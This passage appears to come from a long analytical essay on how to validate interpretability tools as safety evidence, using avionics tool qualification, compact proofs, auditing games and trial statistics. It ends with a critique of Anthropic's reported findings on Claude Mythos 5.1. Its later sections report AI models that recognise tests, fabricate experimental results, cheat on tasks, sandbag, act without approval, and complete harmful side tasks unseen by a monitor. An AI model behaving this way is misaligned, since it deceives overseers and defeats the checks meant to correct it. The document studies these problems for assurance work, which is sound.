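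An internal method might add the most when the behaviour is rare. A stereotype that appears in response to only one request in 100,000 is nearly impossible to find by sampling answers, but a tool might detect the components responsible without a request that triggers the stereotype. The covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula would then be negative, because cases that are hard for one check would be easy for the other.

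But most interpretability tools, like behavioural tests, need texts to run on. If a mechanism is inactive on all the texts used for both, every check will miss it. The developer can reduce this risk by using different texts for the internal search and the behavioural tests, and by including unusual ones in both.

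## Checking the checker

An assessor who accepts an ablation experiment as a check on a circuit tool still has to ask what makes the experiment trustworthy. If the developer points to a benchmark, the same question applies to the benchmark. DO-330 ends this regress by not requiring qualification of the tools used to test a checker at TQL-5. Interpretability has no such rule, so the developer has to end the regress with something the assessor will accept without a further check, such as a checker small enough to read in full, a measured error rate, or a person's judgement.

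### Answers that come with evidence

A certifying algorithm returns evidence along with its answer, so nobody has to trust the program that found the answer. Suppose a program has to divide a group of people between two rooms so that no two enemies share a room. If it finds a way, anyone can confirm it by checking each pair of enemies. If it reports that no way exists, it can name an odd number of people who form a ring in which each is an enemy of the next, such as three mutual enemies. Two rooms aren't enough to keep all the enemies in such a ring apart. Either answer is easy to check, even if the search was complicated.

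Model checkers are programs that test whether a design can ever reach a forbidden state. According to *Proof Certificates*, part of the documentation for the model checker Kind 2, a model checker that finds a violation displays the steps leading to it, but most return no evidence when they report that a design is safe. An interpretability tool that finds no stereotype mechanism likewise gives its user no evidence for that result. Kind 2 supports each claim of safety with a proof that a separate proof checker can examine.

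A proof checker confirms that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. This involves no search and takes very little code. *Safe, Fast, Concurrent Proof Checking for the lambda-Pi Calculus Modulo Rewriting* (2021) mentions a checker written in 308 lines of Python and another whose core is 396 lines of OCaml.

Whatever finds the proof then doesn't need to be reliable. *ProofStudio* (2026) describes a project in which Anthropic and the company Theorem used the language model Claude to write proofs that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries cannot crash, under stated assumptions and limits on the inputs. The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs. But *ProofStudio* distinguishes verification, which shows that a statement follows from its assumptions, from validation, which checks whether the statement captures what people wanted. A correct proof that a model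 never stereotypes "nurse" would not be enough if the requirement should also have covered "midwife".

Aerospace researchers have used this approach to avoid qualifying code generators. Denney and Fischer's *Formal Safety Certification of Auto-Generated Aerospace Software* describes a system that produces a safety proof and explanatory documents for each generated program. In *Practical Proof Checking*, a checker confirmed 129 of the 131 proofs about generated aerospace code that two automatic provers had found. The other two may have been sound, but a developer can't claim credit for a proof that the checker doesn't confirm.

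*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent example, CopilotVerifier, which they built for a NASA tool that generates monitoring programs in C. For each generated program, CopilotVerifier tries to prove that the C code gives the same outputs as the description it came from. The project took just under a year, whereas proving an entire compiler correct has usually taken several people several years. It also exposed bugs, such as generated code that gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0. But an auditor has to trust the software that simulates the C code and the solvers that complete the proofs, which is far more than a few hundred lines of code.

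### What it cost to qualify only the checker

If an unqualified tool can produce proofs, the developer should be able to save money by qualifying only the proof checker. For this reason, Xia and DiVito (2005) proposed simplifying the model checker that a client runs. In *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools*, Tinelli (2015) discussed model checkers whose proofs a much simpler program could check. According to the talk's abstract, however, making a model checker fully certifying is unrealistic because the program is so complex to modify.

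NASA then funded a comparison, which engineers at the avionics company Rockwell Collins and researchers at the University of Iowa carried out from 2014 to 2016. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* calls it a simulated qualification of Kind 2. The task was to confirm that part of a flight guidance system met its requirements. The team prepared one package to qualify Kind 2 itself and another to qualify only Check-It, a checker for Kind 2's proofs. Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues (2017) report the results in *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*.

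| | Qualifying Kind 2 | Qualifying Check-It |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification level | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Operational requirements to verify | 111 | 82 |
| Estimated effort | 100% | about 75% |
| Use with later versions of Kind 2 | needs a new look at each version | possible if the proof format stays the same |

A saving of a quarter is smaller than one might expect. Wagner and colleagues write that the approach was not dramatically easier or cheaper than qualifying the model checker directly, and that certification experts found it harder to follow. The researchers expected most avionics developers to choose direct qualification based on cost and perceived risk alone.

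The size of the checker explains part of this. Check-It has 5,300 lines of C++ and 444 lines of proof rules, and somebody has to review the rules because a faulty one would let through false proofs. The qualification level probably explains more. TQL-5 treats a tool as a black box, so the complexity inside Kind 2 adds little work. TQL-4 has 38 objectives, compared with 14 for TQL-5, and Wagner and colleagues say research tools may lack the development evidence TQL-4 requires. A developer could write that evidence much more easily for a small checker than for a large model checker, but the study did not test this.

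The checker also could not catch translation errors on its own. Kind 2 translates a design into logical formulas before it proves anything about them, so a bad translation could lead to a valid proof about the wrong design. The team therefore added a second proof, which shows that another model checker, JKind, translates the same design into equivalent formulas. This works only if the two programs don't contain the same defect. Wagner and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption because separate teams wrote the programs in different languages, but Knight and Leveson's students also worked separately and still made the same mistakes.

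### Proofs about neural networks

The closest equivalent in interpretability comes from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use an explanation of a network to prove that its accuracy can't fall below some number b. If M is the model, t an input, l the right answer, and f gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the proof establishes that

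E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b,

where E is the average over all inputs in scope.

The proof consists of a program C, which computes b from the model's weights, and a mathematical argument Q, which shows that C never gives a number above the true accuracy for any model with the same design. Reviewers have to check Q only once, and anyone can then run C on a new model. Nobody has to trust whoever proposed the explanation, because a wrong explanation leads to a bound that is low but still valid.

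The researchers trained 151 networks, each with one layer and one attention head, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%. Based on the dimensions in the paper, each had 8,320 weights, compared with 124 million in GPT-2 small. The researchers inspected one network and found that its head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the number it attends to. The others behaved similarly.

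Running all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs establishes the accuracy without any explanation, but the explanation allows shortcuts. For example, the order of the four numbers hardly matters, so one proof assumes the worst order and considers only sequences with at most three different numbers. The table gives the average bound for some of the 102 proof strategies.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of arithmetic operations |
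|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Treat the paths through the model separately and assume the worst order | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also simplify two of the model's matrices | 61.0% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the errors | 0.0003% | 4 million |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The last bound is true but worthless, since random guessing would be right 1.6% of the time.

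Gross and colleagues describe these proofs as pessimal ablation. Where the explanation leaves a value unspecified, the proof assumes the value that would reduce accuracy most, the opposite of Li and Janson's optimal ablation. The proof does this by calculation, without changing activations in a running model. The calculation may include internal states that no input produces, but these can only lower the bound, making a true claim harder to prove. In a patching experiment, by contrast, such states can make a false claim look true.

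Worst-case errors add up. Suppose the right answer leads by 3.0 in the model's raw scores, and twelve unexplained parts can each shift that lead by up to 0.5. If the shifts are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total will rarely exceed 3.0. A proof that doesn't account for how they combine has to allow for 6.0, so it can't guarantee the answer. Gross and colleagues found this problem even in their small networks. Removing the part of the attention that depends on position left average accuracy essentially unchanged, but a proof still has to allow for the harm that part might do. They identify such errors, which compound from one component to the next, as a key obstacle to proofs about larger models.

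An assessor could also give credit for less than it first appears. The theorem is about accuracy, and running every input through the model gives the best bound without any explanation. The evidence for the explanation is that it produced a good bound with far less computation. In the pronoun example, the developer would first have to define the requirement exactly. It might be that changing the occupation never shifts the logit difference by more than 0.1 on a stated set of sentences. The developer would then have to prove that a model thousands of times larger than these meets it.

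Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared compact proofs with clustering, sparse autoencoders and causal circuit analysis, and found the proofs promising because they take account of more of the qualities of a good explanation. Jaburi also co-authored a study of compact proofs, *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), which examined a task for which two earlier papers had proposed inconsistent mechanisms. Its more complete explanation led to a proof that ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The researchers could not get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone, so the proof helped settle a dispute that looking at plausible accounts had not settled. However, the networks had only one hidden layer.

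*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits in vision models using software that proves properties of neural networks. The method can prove that a circuit agrees with the full model over a continuous region of inputs, that the agreement holds over a continuous range of patched values, and that the circuit is minimal in one of several senses. Because the second kind of proof covers a whole range of values, it does not depend on picking the right stand-in value. But the developer still has to justify the range, and changes of wording, unlike small changes to a pixel's brightness, do not form a continuous region.

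### Models with known answers

Nobody can yet prove much of interest about a language model, so the developer has to measure how well the checker works instead. That requires models for which somebody knows the correct answers.

The compiled networks that Miller and colleagues used meet this requirement, but their weights don't resemble those of trained networks. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to ordinary weights by training networks so that chosen components carry out the steps of a known program and the other components don't affect the answer. This training uses interchange interventions, the same kind of swap that DAS relies on, so a checker based on swaps may do better on these networks than on ordinary ones.

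*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a wider benchmark for methods that locate circuits or variables. It includes an InterpBench network, whose circuit is known, but nobody knows the right circuit for ordinary language models, so the benchmark scores methods on those models by interventions. For instance, it measures how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the researchers ablate everything else. DAS did best at locating variables, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. These results can help someone choose a tool, but an assessor can't use them to judge whether interventions are a sound check, because the scoring assumes that they are and DAS is trained on much the same kind of test it is scored on.

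A developer can test the checker more directly on a network with a known circuit. Someone who is not running the check writes a list of true and false claims about the network, and the checker judges each one without being told which are true. Accepting a false claim is a miss, and rejecting a true claim is a false alarm. Both need to be reported, because a checker that rejects every claim has no misses but raises a false alarm on every true claim.

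### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a language model and other teams try to find it. The best-known example is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). They trained a model to exploit the biases of the systems that score answers during training, and to hide this. Three of four teams found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and behavioural tests. The fourth team, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed.

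The game is good evidence that people with internal access can find such a flaw, but it is a weak measurement. All four teams examined the same flawed model, so it can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. The successful teams also combined several methods, which makes it hard to credit any single tool.

Later games replaced people with AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that an agent found this hidden objective in 13% of its investigations, and in 42% when the researchers combined findings from many investigations. A second agent was given a description of a behaviour and wrote a test for it. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it 88% of the time. These rates come from different tasks and can't be compared exactly, but confirming a stated suspicion seems much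 easier than searching without one.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) tested whether auditors could distinguish models that deliberately performed below their ability from sound models. The auditors could not do so reliably. Brief extra training brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the sound models too, so using it as a detector would cause false alarms. An auditing game without sound models would not have revealed this problem.

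### How many trials are enough

Suppose a checker misses a share p of false claims. The chance that it makes no mistake in n independent trials is (1 - p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, we set this chance to 5%:

p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Trials without a miss | Upper limit on the miss rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
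| 14 | 19% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

To claim a miss rate below 1%, the developer needs about 300 trials without a single miss. With one miss, it needs about 470. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, so showing that both rates are below 1% takes about 600 trials, half with false claims and half with true ones.

The first row shows the three successful teams in the hidden-objective game. Even if we treat them as independent trials and leave out the team without access, their record is compatible with missing such a flaw more than half the time.

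The formula assumes that trials are independent, which is hard to achieve. A developer can write thousands of false claims about one network in a minute, for example by naming the wrong four heads, but if that network has an unusual structure, the checker may be right about all of them or wrong about all of them. If 300 trials cover 15 kinds of flaw with 20 variants of each, it may be fair to count all 300 as independent when predicting how the checker will handle a new variant of a familiar kind, but for a new kind of flaw the count is closer to 15, and the limit is about 18%.

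*AuditBench* (2026) illustrates the problem at the scale researchers can now manage. It contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. These 14 are not a random sample, but if they were, even a tool that caught everything in the collection would fall in the second row of the table for a kind of behaviour outside it.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A miss rate on planted flaws applies to natural ones only if the two kinds are about equally hard to find. Planted flaws may well be easier. Adding one flaw in a short burst of training may leave a distinct trace, while a stereotype about occupations learned from billions of sentences is likely to be mixed up with everything else the model learned about them.

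*AuditBench* gives some direct evidence that the way a flaw is planted affects how easily it is found. Models trained on invented documents describing the behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it, and further training to resist discovery made the flaws harder to find. Liu and Chen's test similarly caught one family of planted pathways much better than another. If miss rates vary with the method of planting, there is little reason to expect the miss rate for natural flaws to match that of any one method.

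If the planted flaws differ from natural ones, the measured miss rate can be much too low. Suppose a checker misses 1% of flaws that resemble the planted ones and 30% of those that don't, and a quarter of natural flaws are of the second kind. The overall miss rate is 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 30%, or about 8%. The developer would have run 300 trials to establish a figure of 1%, which is too low by a factor of eight.

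A developer can reduce this risk by planting flaws in several ways and reporting the worst miss rate as well as the average. Natural flaws that people have already found by other means are also good tests. There are fewer of them, and they may be easier to find than those still undiscovered, but nobody designed them to test the checker. Even unrealistic planted flaws can show that a checker is inadequate, because it should at least find the easy ones.

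### Human review

Both industries let people do much of the checking, and someone always has to decide whether a requirement or claim expresses what was wanted. For example, someone has to decide what counts as a stereotype, which can't be done with a proof checker.

People are much less reliable at judging whether an explanation of a network is true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite several studies in which plausible explanations turned out to be incomplete or unrelated to what the model does. Reading a feature's label beside the texts that activate it can reveal an obvious mistake, but not whether the model uses the feature. Even ordinary code is hard to check by reading. Scott and colleagues built CopilotVerifier partly because auditors struggle to tell with confidence that a generated monitor cannot crash, even though those monitors are short C programs without loops.

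Checking every output can also take too long. If a sparse autoencoder has 100,000 features and a reviewer spends two minutes on each label, the job takes about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. A random sample of 300 labels takes ten hours. If the reviewer finds no wrong labels in the sample, we can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of all labels are wrong in a way the reviewer would notice. If the reviewer notices only half of all wrong labels, then at most about 2% of all labels are wrong.

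The developer can test which errors the reviewer notices by mixing deliberately wrong labels into the sample. The reviewer has a miss rate and a false-alarm rate, and estimating them takes as many trials as it would for any other checker. Sampling supports only claims about the whole set, such as the share of labels that are right. If the developer relies on one feature to disable a stereotype, finding no errors in a sample of 300 other labels is little evidence that this feature's label is right.

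### Qualification under another name

One can object that measuring the checker defeats the purpose of checking outputs, which was to avoid qualifying a tool. The developer ends up stating what the checker must do, testing it on known cases and recording the results, and these steps make up most of qualification at TQL-5.

The objection is largely right, since FAQ D.7 of DO-330 moves the demand for qualification from the tool to an automated checker instead of removing it. The developer can hope that a narrow checker costs much less to qualify than a broad tool. But in the Kind 2 study, which is the best evidence on this, the saving was about a quarter, so a developer can't cite it to promise an assessor a large saving.

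However, the saving would be larger if one checker could be reused across releases or tools. Suppose qualifying a tool takes 100 units of work and qualifying its checker takes 75. If the tool has five releases that each need full qualification, the totals are 500 for the tool and 75 for the checker, provided that the checker can stay the same. Interpretability tools change often, so this matters more for them than for a mature compiler. A single checker can also serve several tools if their claims are in the same form.

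A checker with a narrow job also needs fewer trials. A tool meant to find any of ten kinds of mechanism needs trials on all ten, or about 3,000 flawed models for a 1% limit on each, while a checker that only tests whether a named set of heads affects a pronoun needs trials for that question alone. The results of Anthropic's two auditing agents suggest that a checker may also be able to do a narrow job well enough to pass.

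The advantage mostly disappears for a null result, because the checker has to search as widely as the original tool. Only a proof would avoid this search, because it covers every case in its scope at once, but researchers have so far produced proofs only for small networks.

A proof checker also stays reliable when the language model changes, because the rules of logic don't depend on what is being checked. But a miss rate measured on 300 flawed copies of one model may not hold for the next version, so the developer has to repeat at least some of the trials. An assessor should ask what the repeat trials will cost before accepting that the checker was the cheaper option.

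## Judging a published case against the five conditions

AI developers usually publish a system card with each new model, a report on how they tested the model and what they found. For several of its cards, Anthropic used interpretability tools to check whether the model recognises a safety test as a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This affects how far the rest of the card can be trusted, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass the tests and misbehave in use.

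### Two steering experiments

Anthropic combined an interpretability finding with an intervention in its work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training and became active on a series of emails designed to trick the model into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these features by steering, the model mentioned being in a test much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Tim Hua, an outside commentator, explains that the researchers steered along sparse autoencoder features and along directions derived from contrasting phrases, which presented a scenario as either fiction or real.

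The steering result has at least three possible explanations. The most obvious is that the model had been behaving well partly because it noticed the test. But the label "fake or suspicious content" could also refer to suspicious content in general, so the steering may have removed some of the model's general caution, which could make it easier to draw into misuse even when nobody is testing it. Strong steering can also damage a model. Steering along random directions of the same size shows how much of an effect comes from damage, but it can't separate the first two explanations. To separate them, researchers could suppress the same features during realistic requests that the model does not treat as tests, and see whether it still becomes less careful.

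The same ambiguity came up with Claude Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic tried attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features, among other tools. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the result in his review of the system card, *Claude Opus 4.6*. Suppressing the representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever deploys the model. Anthropic suggested that the model might cooperate with misuse more often in real use than in tests, or that its processing of whether it is in a test might be part of how it recognises misuse in both settings. Mowshowitz says it should not be so difficult to find out which is right.

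He also notes that the steering made the model mention tests less often but generally had little effect on its unspoken awareness of them. If much of that awareness remained, a modest change in behaviour does not show that awareness has only a modest effect. A checker who suppresses a representation should therefore measure how much of it is left.

### What Anthropic reported about Claude Mythos 5.1

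Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, uses a newer tool. It is a good case to judge against the five conditions because Anthropic explains which transcripts it examined, how people reviewed the findings and what it concluded from them.

The tool is a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built it from two language models that both start as copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The first model, V, turns an activation h into a short text V(h). The second, R, produces an estimate of h from that text alone. Training reduces the difference between R(V(h)) and h.

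A text that allows a good reconstruction must carry a lot of information about the activation. But as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, the training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. An explanation can contain false details as long as they do not make the reconstruction worse. In the researchers' evaluations, explanations for three Claude models did become more informative as training went on.

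For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave this tool to an AI investigator based on Claude. The investigator read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged as concerning and looked for places where the model's internal representations differed from what it wrote or went beyond what it did. Claude then sorted the findings into patterns of behaviour, and people reviewed the patterns and the flagged cases. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model.

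The card lists ten patterns. In one, the model takes a consequential action nobody asked for while representing the user as having approved it. In another, it reasons at length about whether to take a harmful action that, according to the explanations, it has already decided to take. Anthropic describes two cases in detail:

- In a simulated conversation lasting many months, the model supported a user who had become heavily dependent on it, and it behaved well. Nobody mentioned grading, but the explanations included phrases such as "reward-model scoring example". Much later, the model's visible reasoning briefly considered whether the scenario was a roleplay or a consistency test.
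- In a coding session, the model claimed that its second strategy for a computer game "wins decisively" in its runs. It had no means of running code. At those words, one explanation described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

Anthropic concluded that the patterns were consistent with earlier models and that none indicated significant misalignment. It checked these findings through human review, and its section on model internals reports no steering experiment, second interpretability method or control for them.

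*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from the card for the next version, Mythos 5.2. An AI judge scored each transcript of an automated audit from 1 to 10, based on what an investigator with interpretability tools had found. A score of 6 or more means the findings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The judge gave that score to 35% of transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

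### Checking the positive finding

We can apply the five conditions to the claim that the model internally treats some conversations as tests without mentioning it.

| Condition | What Anthropic showed | What is missing | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | ten patterns, two with detailed cases; later, a share of audit transcripts | evidence that the awareness changes what the model does | suppressing the awareness, or making the test more realistic, and measuring behaviour |
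| Discrimination | people reviewed the patterns and flagged cases | how often the pipeline reports awareness that isn't there | giving the investigator explanations from other conversations |
| Representative states | activations from ordinary runs, with no intervention | the same readings from the released model and from real use | matched test and real conversations, run on the final snapshot |
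| Independence | human reviewers | a second method for the same findings | a probe trained on conversations that people labelled as test or real |
| Trusted checker | success of the tool on a separate auditing benchmark | error rates for the investigator and the reviewers | mixing invented findings with real ones before the review |

The claim is strongest on the condition of representative states, because the tool reads activations without changing them. The early snapshot is still a weakness, because later training may have changed how the model represents tests.

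Independence is a more serious problem. In the published method, the model that writes the explanations (V) starts as a copy of the model it describes, and Claude also investigated the transcripts and sorted the findings. The emotional-support conversation was synthetic, and the explanation called it "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". The model under study may have recognised this, or V may have recognised the conversation's style from other information in the activation and added the description itself. A later remark about a roleplay by the model under study somewhat supports the first possibility.

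The coding case needs a different control. Anyone can tell from the transcript that the model made up the result, because the session had no tools for running code. The interpretability tool is needed only for the claim that the model knew it was doing so, which would make the statement a lie instead of a mistake. To test this claim, the researchers could run a similar session in which the model actually tests both strategies and writes the same kind of notes. If the explanations still describe a fabricated experiment, they reflect the style of the notes and not the model's knowledge.

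Discrimination is especially important here because the investigator was told to look for mismatches between internal representations and visible behaviour, and a capable language model asked to find mismatches may find them in almost anything. Swapping explanations between conversations would measure this directly. If the judge gives a score of 6 or more to 35% of transcripts with the real explanations and to 5% with explanations from other conversations, the real explanations clearly carry information about their conversations. If the second figure is 30%, most of the result comes from the investigator and the judge.

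Human review offers some protection, but a reviewer can reject a true finding as easily as accept a false one. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Fable 5.2 on tasks that could be solved by cheating. After skimming the runs that a grader had marked as cheating, peralice at first suspected errors in the grader, because the model's account of its work looked convincing. A closer reading showed that the model had reported slightly different numbers from those in its code.

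### Whether the awareness changes behaviour

The judge's threshold, a score of 6, requires that awareness of a test shaped a choice, which is a causal claim. The judge decides this by reading, but a description of an activation doesn't show what the model would have done without that activation. cheema makes a related complaint about the Mythos 5.2 card, that Anthropic estimates neither the direction nor the size of the effect.

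Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 2% of transcripts, all of them among the 65% in which awareness played no part. The true rate depends heavily on how many of the other 35% would have gone wrong in real use, which the 35% figure doesn't measure. If they would have gone wrong at the same rate as the 65%, the true rate is about 3.1%. If a fifth of them would have gone wrong, it is 9%.

Anthropic gave a partial answer for a different model, Claude Sonnet 5, whose internal representations appeared to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. But Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

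A behavioural experiment can address the question without any interpretability tool. peralice added one line to a task prompt, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, and counted how often the model took a forbidden shortcut.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line | Audit transcripts scored 6 or more for awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
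| Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | 57% | 53% | 35% |
| Fable 5.2 / Mythos 5.2 | 34% | 7% | 43% |

The awareness score rose by 8 percentage points between the two versions, while the effect of the line grew from 4 points to 27. If the task is at all typical, the share of transcripts with a high score is a poor measure of how much awareness changes behaviour. But this was only one task, peralice calls the results very tentative, and Fable 5.1 may have barely reacted because it had already recognised the test. Still, such an experiment takes little effort compared with an internal analysis and is open to almost none of the same errors, so an assessor should expect to see one beside the awareness scores.

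### Checking the conclusion that nothing serious is wrong

Anthropic's conclusion that none of the patterns indicates significant misalignment needs a separate assessment, because a tool's findings can all be correct even if it misses the worst problem.

The choice of transcripts limits this conclusion most. The investigator examined only transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged, so it could not find problems in those the monitoring had missed. Suppose the monitoring misses 20% of seriously misaligned transcripts and the internal review misses 50% of those it examines. If both examined every transcript and their errors were independent, together they would miss 10%. With the review limited to flagged transcripts, they would miss 20%. If the researchers also dismissed a flag whenever the review found nothing alarming, the total missed would rise to 60%, because they would dismiss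 half of the 80% that the monitoring caught.

The conclusion also depends on what counts as significant. The patterns include knowingly doing something against the rules and describing it as routine. Anthropic had similarly already reported that Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive while it took them. A reader could reasonably call this misalignment, and Anthropic gives no rule for when such a pattern becomes significant. In his review of the next card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz complains more generally that the company gathers a lot of data and then judges by feel, though he tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low.

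Anthropic checked for sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous abilities, by having a grader model read 500 transcripts from a version trained without safeguards and 300 from Mythos 5.1. The grader rated none above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. If we treat the transcripts as independent, the upper limits on the rate of sandbagging at 95% confidence are about 0.6% and 1.0%, respectively. These limits cover only sandbagging that the grader would notice, and skilled sandbagging is hard to notice. The check was behavioural, and Anthropic did not report a check of the models' internals for the same transcripts.

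Anthropic also tested whether the model could hide misbehaviour if it tried. A model could evade a short test by misbehaving very rarely, so the researchers told Mythos 5.1 to take a harmless action 1% of the time. In the three settings where it had to find its own source of randomness, it never took the action in 4,000 attempts. But when told to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, it succeeded in about 22% of attempts in one set of realistic software environments, even without extended reasoning. A model's inability to act at a very low rate can therefore rule out that way of evading the tests, but not others.

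The conclusion is part of a larger safety argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that unknown severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely. One of the four claims supporting this rests on the alignment assessment, the part of a system card that contains the internal analyses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card, still rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and refers to that report.

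To support an absence claim with the internal analysis itself, Anthropic would have to measure the pipeline's error rates in an auditing game that includes sound models, and review transcripts that the monitoring had not flagged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a first step with an automated benchmark in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the new tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. That is encouraging, but one misaligned model is not enough to estimate a miss rate.

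### What credit the findings can earn

The findings are already good enough as a source of hypotheses. Each one points to a particular place in a transcript where a person can check what happened, and a false lead wastes only the time spent checking it. This worked well in the coding case. It would be reasonable to run extra tests because of such a finding even though the tool has not met all five conditions, since a mistake would only make the assessment more thorough than necessary.

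The findings deserve some credit, as supporting evidence alongside behavioural tests, for the narrow claim that Mythos 5.1 sometimes represents a conversation as a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated similar findings about Opus 4.6 by using other interpretability techniques and varying the prompts. This makes the claim more plausible for a later model from the same family, but it still needs to be checked on Mythos 5.1. The stronger claim, that awareness of being tested shaped the model's choices in 35% of audit transcripts, should get no credit until Anthropic reports an experiment that changes that awareness and measures the effect on behaviour.

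The findings give no grounds for dropping another test. The positive findings are a reason to add tests, since they suggest that good behaviour in the existing ones may not carry over to real use. The conclusion of absence fails on coverage and discrimination, and nobody has measured the checker's miss rate. Anthropic does not appear to be using the findings to justify dropping tests. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company accepts that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect and intends to keep parallel lines of argument. If someone later cited the conclusion of absence to shorten the behavioural audit, the tool would move from criterion 3 to criterion 2.

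### How much weight researchers think such evidence can bear

The hopeful view is that interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. A sufficiently capable deceptive model can give whatever answers its testers want, but faking its internal processes should be much harder. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar case in a 2025 essay on the urgency of interpretability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise hope that a tool that translates activations into words could make a model's internal state directly legible.

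The Mythos 5.1 card contains some evidence for the premise. When asked to control what appeared in its written reasoning, the model did so better than most earlier Claude models. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If people can rely less on what a model writes, evidence from its activations becomes more valuable.

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the studies of self-repair and of the interpretability illusion discussed earlier, used to accept the hopeful view but argued against it in 2025. He agrees that behavioural methods have deep flaws, but objects that people judge interpretability by a lower standard, although its problems are equally basic. Tools miss features or misdescribe them, and nobody has a ground truth to check them against. A model's behaviour may also depend on a long tail of special cases that no tidy explanation includes, and a capable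 model might learn to organise its computations so that the tools can't read them.

Nanda's argument about proving a negative matters most for the Mythos 5.1 case. To conclude that a model contains no mechanism for deception, researchers would have to know how much of the model they need to understand, and Nanda asks whether that is 90%, 99% or 99.99%. He is more optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, but thinks that failing to find it is weak evidence that it is absent. He tentatively suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome. Showing a miss rate of 0.1% or lower would take about 3,000 independent trials without a miss.

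Nanda still wants interpretability as one of several layers of defence. Probes that need little compute could monitor a model in use and trigger a more compute-intensive check when they detect something. Steering could make a model treat a test as real, as Anthropic attempted with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Researchers could also use interpretability tools to find possible explanations for strange behaviour, then verify them by other means. He thinks even an inaccurate method adds value if it provides some signal and its errors are not correlated with those of the other layers.

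Developers most need to demonstrate that last condition. In the Mythos 5.1 analysis, the internal review used transcripts selected by behavioural monitoring, so the two layers were bound to miss some of the same problems. Nanda is only tentatively pessimistic about the future, since large numbers of AI researchers might find better methods. The two sides disagree less about today's evidence than about where the field is heading. Both can accept the positive findings as useful leads, but concluding that problems are absent requires a reliability that the hopeful side expects interpretability to reach and Nanda doubts current research will deliver.

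*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, starts from the premise that behavioural tests alone can't give regulators verifiable guarantees. It sets out eight requirements for auditing a model's internals. Experts in the field where the model is used should define the safety property, and technical auditors should find and validate the circuits responsible for it. The explanations should be translated faithfully into the experts' own concepts, with an estimate of how much they cover. Any correction to the model should be checked for side effects and for whether it lasts.

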